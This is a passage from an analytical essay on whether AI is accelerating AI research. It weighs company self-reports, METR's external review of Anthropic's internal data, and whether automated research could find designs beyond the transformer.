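All these forecasts assume that people will look for the next design. AI systems already do part of that work, and developers have published estimates of how much it speeds them up. In its documentation for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated that its progress was 1.7 times as fast as a result. In informal polls in October 2026, its employees said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.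 These claims are all self-reported by companies with a commercial interest in them.

People also judge their own productivity badly. In a METR trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers believed that AI tools of early 2025 had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey partly for this reason and partly for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

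METR's report of 5 November is the best outside check so far. Its researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. They found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's overall estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also gives METR's very uncertain judgment that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, which implies that Anthropic would have moved about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

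The check isn't fully independent, because Anthropic supplied the data and removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful. The index behind the 1.9 figure covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate real progress. The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

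A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company can both be roughly right. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and didn't speed up the rest, the work as a whole would go only about twice as fast. The rest might include waiting for large training runs to finish, which faster programming wouldn't shorten.

AI could shorten the wait for a new paradigm by speeding up research. The elapsed-time rule gives a median wait of nine years for another advance on the scale of the transformer, which would fall to four and a half if AI doubled the pace of research from now on. It's unclear whether AI can do this, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and inventing an architecture isn't one. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. According to Sarma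 and colleagues, some sceptics doubt that current systems could ever invent the design that replaces them.

Automating AI research could widen or narrow the range of designs. Unusual architectures now fail partly because nobody has written fast software for them, and AI programmers could write that software for many candidates at once. Ideas that lost out because they didn't suit existing tools would then be tried again. But an automated search needs a score it can compute quickly, so it might keep choosing small improvements to transformers, which show their value in short experiments, over a design that only works at large scale.

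Much of the improvement may not involve new designs. Genewein and colleagues distinguish AI systems that improve the code and architecture of their successors from those that produce better data for them. AlphaZero went from random play to superhuman chess by producing better data, while its design stayed fixed. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the company's recent speed-up came from each method. McCandlish said in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company withheld the details because they were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.
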